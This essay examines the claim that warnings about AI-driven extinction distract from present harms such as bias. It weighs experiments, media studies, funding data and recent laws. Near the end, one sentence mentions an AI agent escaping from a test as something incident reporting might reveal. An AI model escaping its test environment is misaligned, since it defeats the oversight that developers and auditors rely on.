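Many researchers who study injustices such as biased lending believe that talk of human extinction makes those injustices harder to correct. The distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms, came up repeatedly in disputes over the 2023 open letters. People use the term to mean at least four things, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

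The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can be about individuals, who might read such warnings and worry less about biased software. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in Noema in 2023 that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. They worried mainly about attention being drawn away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The claim can also be about the media. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists who blame technology leaders for predicting distant disasters and reporters for inviting those predictions.

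Other critics worry about money and research effort. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) asserts that funding goes to forms of governance that nobody can design before the feared systems exist. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, has complained that resources and legislators' attention have shifted away from present harms.

The most common claim is about regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender accuse AI companies of publishing research that misdirects regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". They cite the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023, which they consider toothless. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the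 BBC in May 2026 that the companies' warnings draw public attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

### Nature's editorial and Price's reply

The hypothesis appeared most prominently in a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

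The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied within a month. In *Nature and the machines*, he and Matthew Connelly called the editorial "a serious failure of judgement". The published version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), rests on the risk management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors, for example, treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

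Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at a supplier warned that cold could damage the rocket seals, and managers overruled them. Price suggests that the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone is at most about 1 in 10 million, roughly the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. Nature's editors would therefore have needed near certainty to dismiss the concerns of scientists such as Stuart Russell as "fearmongering narratives", and Price doubts that they had the expertise to be that sure.

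Price adds that the usual objection to such reasoning, that it gives weight to every far-fetched prediction of doom, does not apply to AI because the probabilities claimed for it are far from tiny. His reply shows that an improbable catastrophe can deserve serious study, but Nature also complained about what the discussion displaces. Someone could accept Price's principle and still object if hearings on extinction replaced hearings on biased policing software. Price asks why people should not care about both, and recommends joint work so that limited money goes further. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether the two concerns compete for attention and money.

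### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues set out the hypothesis as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed in the table. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

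| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it take attention from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since investment can support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly; academics and civil society are prominent too | Unlikely; executives have long been powerful in many industries | It could |
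| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful; companies use other strategies | Possibly, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

The last two columns require causal evidence. To show that warnings of extinction increased investment, for example, a researcher would have to estimate how much investors would have put into AI without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues find no such evidence and conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

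That conclusion is fair, but an unsupported claim may still be true. Their own explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear, is plausible but equally untested. Some of their examples are also weak evidence. Google took an image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, but that shows only how one company responded to one embarrassing incident. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

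The second premise depends on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues think it often doesn't, but they concede that some measures compete. Removing biased and toxic text from training data helps with present harms but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A developer with few staff would have to choose between that work and work on preventing a catastrophe.

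### What headlines do to people's worries

The claim about individuals is the easiest to test by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in June for Study 3. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

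Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact if they occurred.

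The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. The p-values in brackets measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If none of the 69 preregistered hypotheses were true, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, so the table uses the p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
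|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

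The extinction headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI can cause existential harm. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it slightly. Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is awkward because it only just missed the threshold after adjustment. It was about 5 per cent of the scale's range. The increase in belief in existential harm was 6 or 7 per cent of its own scale, so the distraction, if real, was almost as large as the main effect. It would also fit a suggestion in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. For example, a biased loan decision may seem less serious to someone who has just read about extinction.

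Study 3 did not replicate the result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Study 3 was also larger, and its participants each rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind. But Study 3 included no Britons, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain.

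The impact question may not have measured impact well in either study. In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential harms, if they occurred, about as high as that of immediate ones. Few people who took the question literally would consider the end of humanity no worse than misinformation, so some participants may have been rating something else, such as general concern.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. They cannot show the effect of years of coverage, because the participants, including the control group, had already lived through the warnings of 2023, and they gave their ratings in the same survey in which they read the headlines.

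Ratings also differ from decisions about limited resources. A participant can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days among issues. If it spends six days on extinction, four remain for everything else, even if every member still cares deeply about bias. Editors, donors and ministers make similar choices, and they may respond to lobbyists or famous scientists more than to public opinion. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article is therefore broader than their evidence. Testing the claim about agendas would require records of hearings, budgets and bills from before and after the warnings, ideally alongside similar records from places where the warnings received little coverage.

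### Does extinction crowd out other news?

Extinction takes up a small share of news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that 50.6 per cent of articles in a worldwide sample focused on societal risks and 7.24 per cent on existential risks. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common kind overall, although right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use. Their study cannot show what share of coverage was about extinction, because it used the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, which has no heading for it.

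*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that media coverage of AI shifted towards "a more cautious and even alarmist stance" after November 2022, though the method cannot establish what caused the shift. Coverage also grew so much that almost any topic related to AI gained space.

That growth makes shares and totals easy to confuse. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI one year, including 40 about present harms, and 500 the next, including 150 about present harms. The share has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, while the number of articles about present harms has almost quadrupled. A critic looking at the share would conclude that present harms were being crowded out, while a defender looking at the total would conclude that they were getting more attention. Neither figure measures prominence, and a front-page warning signed by famous scientists may influence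 a minister more than twenty articles on the inside pages.

### Money and research

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who compared attention and funding before and after the warnings of that spring. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased, and several prominent critics of the warnings, including Bender, gained followers on social media faster than before. Using a statistical model of the search data, Grunewald found that interest in existential risk mostly had no clear effect on interest in present harms or the people who study them. The exceptions were slightly less interest in copyright and AI ethics, and more in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. The model assumes that no hidden factor influenced several of these searches at once, which Grunewald concedes is unrealistic.

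Funding for two of the best-known organisations also grew. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It gave Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on society.

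These figures suggest that support did not collapse immediately. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, so any effect might not appear within a few months, and the grants might have been larger without the warnings. The dispute may also have brought critics followers and money, which would not necessarily help workers rejected by biased software.

Later announcements suggest that funding for both causes continued to grow. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on existential risk, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. That October ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million effort to make AI serve people in areas such as work, education and democracy. These announcements are not enough to work out how total funding is divided, because funders count projects differently and AI companies do not publish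 most of what they spend on research into either kind of harm.

### The "visibility gap"

A more serious version of the hypothesis concerns what governments choose to discuss. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, affecting individuals, society and the living environment. Bias and discrimination were especially common subjects. They argue that there is a "visibility gap" between this research and the agendas of prominent international initiatives, such as Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, which favoured technical safety and catastrophic risks.

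The summit supports their description. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said beforehand that other international processes and national policy were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison fails for some present harms because no single country can easily regulate the work that causes them. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, for example, describe supply chains in which workers in many countries label data for a few large companies.

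However, they reviewed only the research side of the gap and did not measure how much of its agenda each government gave to each harm. The gap also does not prove that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. They attribute it to a combination of power, private interests and geopolitical priorities, any of which could have kept exploited workers off the agenda even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

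Their most useful point is that neglect can sustain itself. Some harms are indirect and hard to observe, such as damage from mining the minerals used in computer chips. If governments do not pay anyone to measure these harms, evidence remains sparse, and officials can then cite that as a reason to focus on something else.

Two later decisions fit their concern better than the summit does. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* likewise dropped bias and privacy. Both decisions narrowed the scope for studying some present harms, but extinction did not simply take their place, because the institute's new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too. The distraction hypothesis, as people usually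 state it, does not describe this shift from fairness to security.

### Which harms do recent laws address?

Recent American laws do not mostly concern future catastrophes, as they would if warnings of extinction had taken over lawmaking. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

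A year later Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed a law from the same session that addresses an immediate harm. It requires companies that offer AI companions to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Grunewald and, separately, Swoboda and colleagues cite Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract from present harms. The order dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement as well as the dangers of advanced models. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, removing both kinds of protection, and presented the change as a way to free American companies to innovate. Newsom had likewise worried in 2024 that the bill he vetoed would hold back innovation. These cases suggest that the wish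 to develop AI quickly was a greater obstacle to both kinds of regulation than competition between them.

A handful of laws cannot settle the question. They were passed or rejected for many reasons, and a count of laws does not measure how well officials enforce them. A law can also look balanced but favour one side. If its duties apply only to models above a certain size, for example, they will not cover a small program that screens job applicants, however many people it treats unfairly.

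### Does the distraction run the other way?

If attention is finite, hearings on bias leave less time to prepare for a catastrophe, just as hearings on extinction leave less time for bias. Price warns against focusing on one kind of risk to the exclusion of the other "in either direction", but there has been much less study of whether attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read only about immediate harms, but their article reports effect sizes only for the extinction headlines.

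Newsom's veto offers some support for the reverse claim, that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction. He argued that a bill limited to the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove equally or more disruptive. Concern about ordinary systems became a reason not to regulate the most powerful ones. But his worry about innovation could also explain the veto, and he signed the narrower law a year later, which suggests that any such effect did not last.

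Some people who take existential risk seriously deny that it competes with present harms for attention. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that the danger of catastrophe is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, describe a "false appearance of scarcity" and argue that work on safe machines would help with many of the problems that sceptics put first. Richards and his co-authors, who reject the emphasis on extinction, similarly think that dealing with present concerns can also reduce long-term dangers, for instance by keeping unreliable AI away from nuclear weapons.

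Whether the causes compete depends on the policy. A duty to report incidents could reveal both a biased hiring tool and an agent that escaped from a test, and independent auditors with access to a company's models could look for either problem. But auditors have limited time, and hours spent checking loan decisions can't also be used to check whether a model can help design a pathogen. Both sides would therefore benefit from larger audit budgets and from rules that address both kinds of harm.
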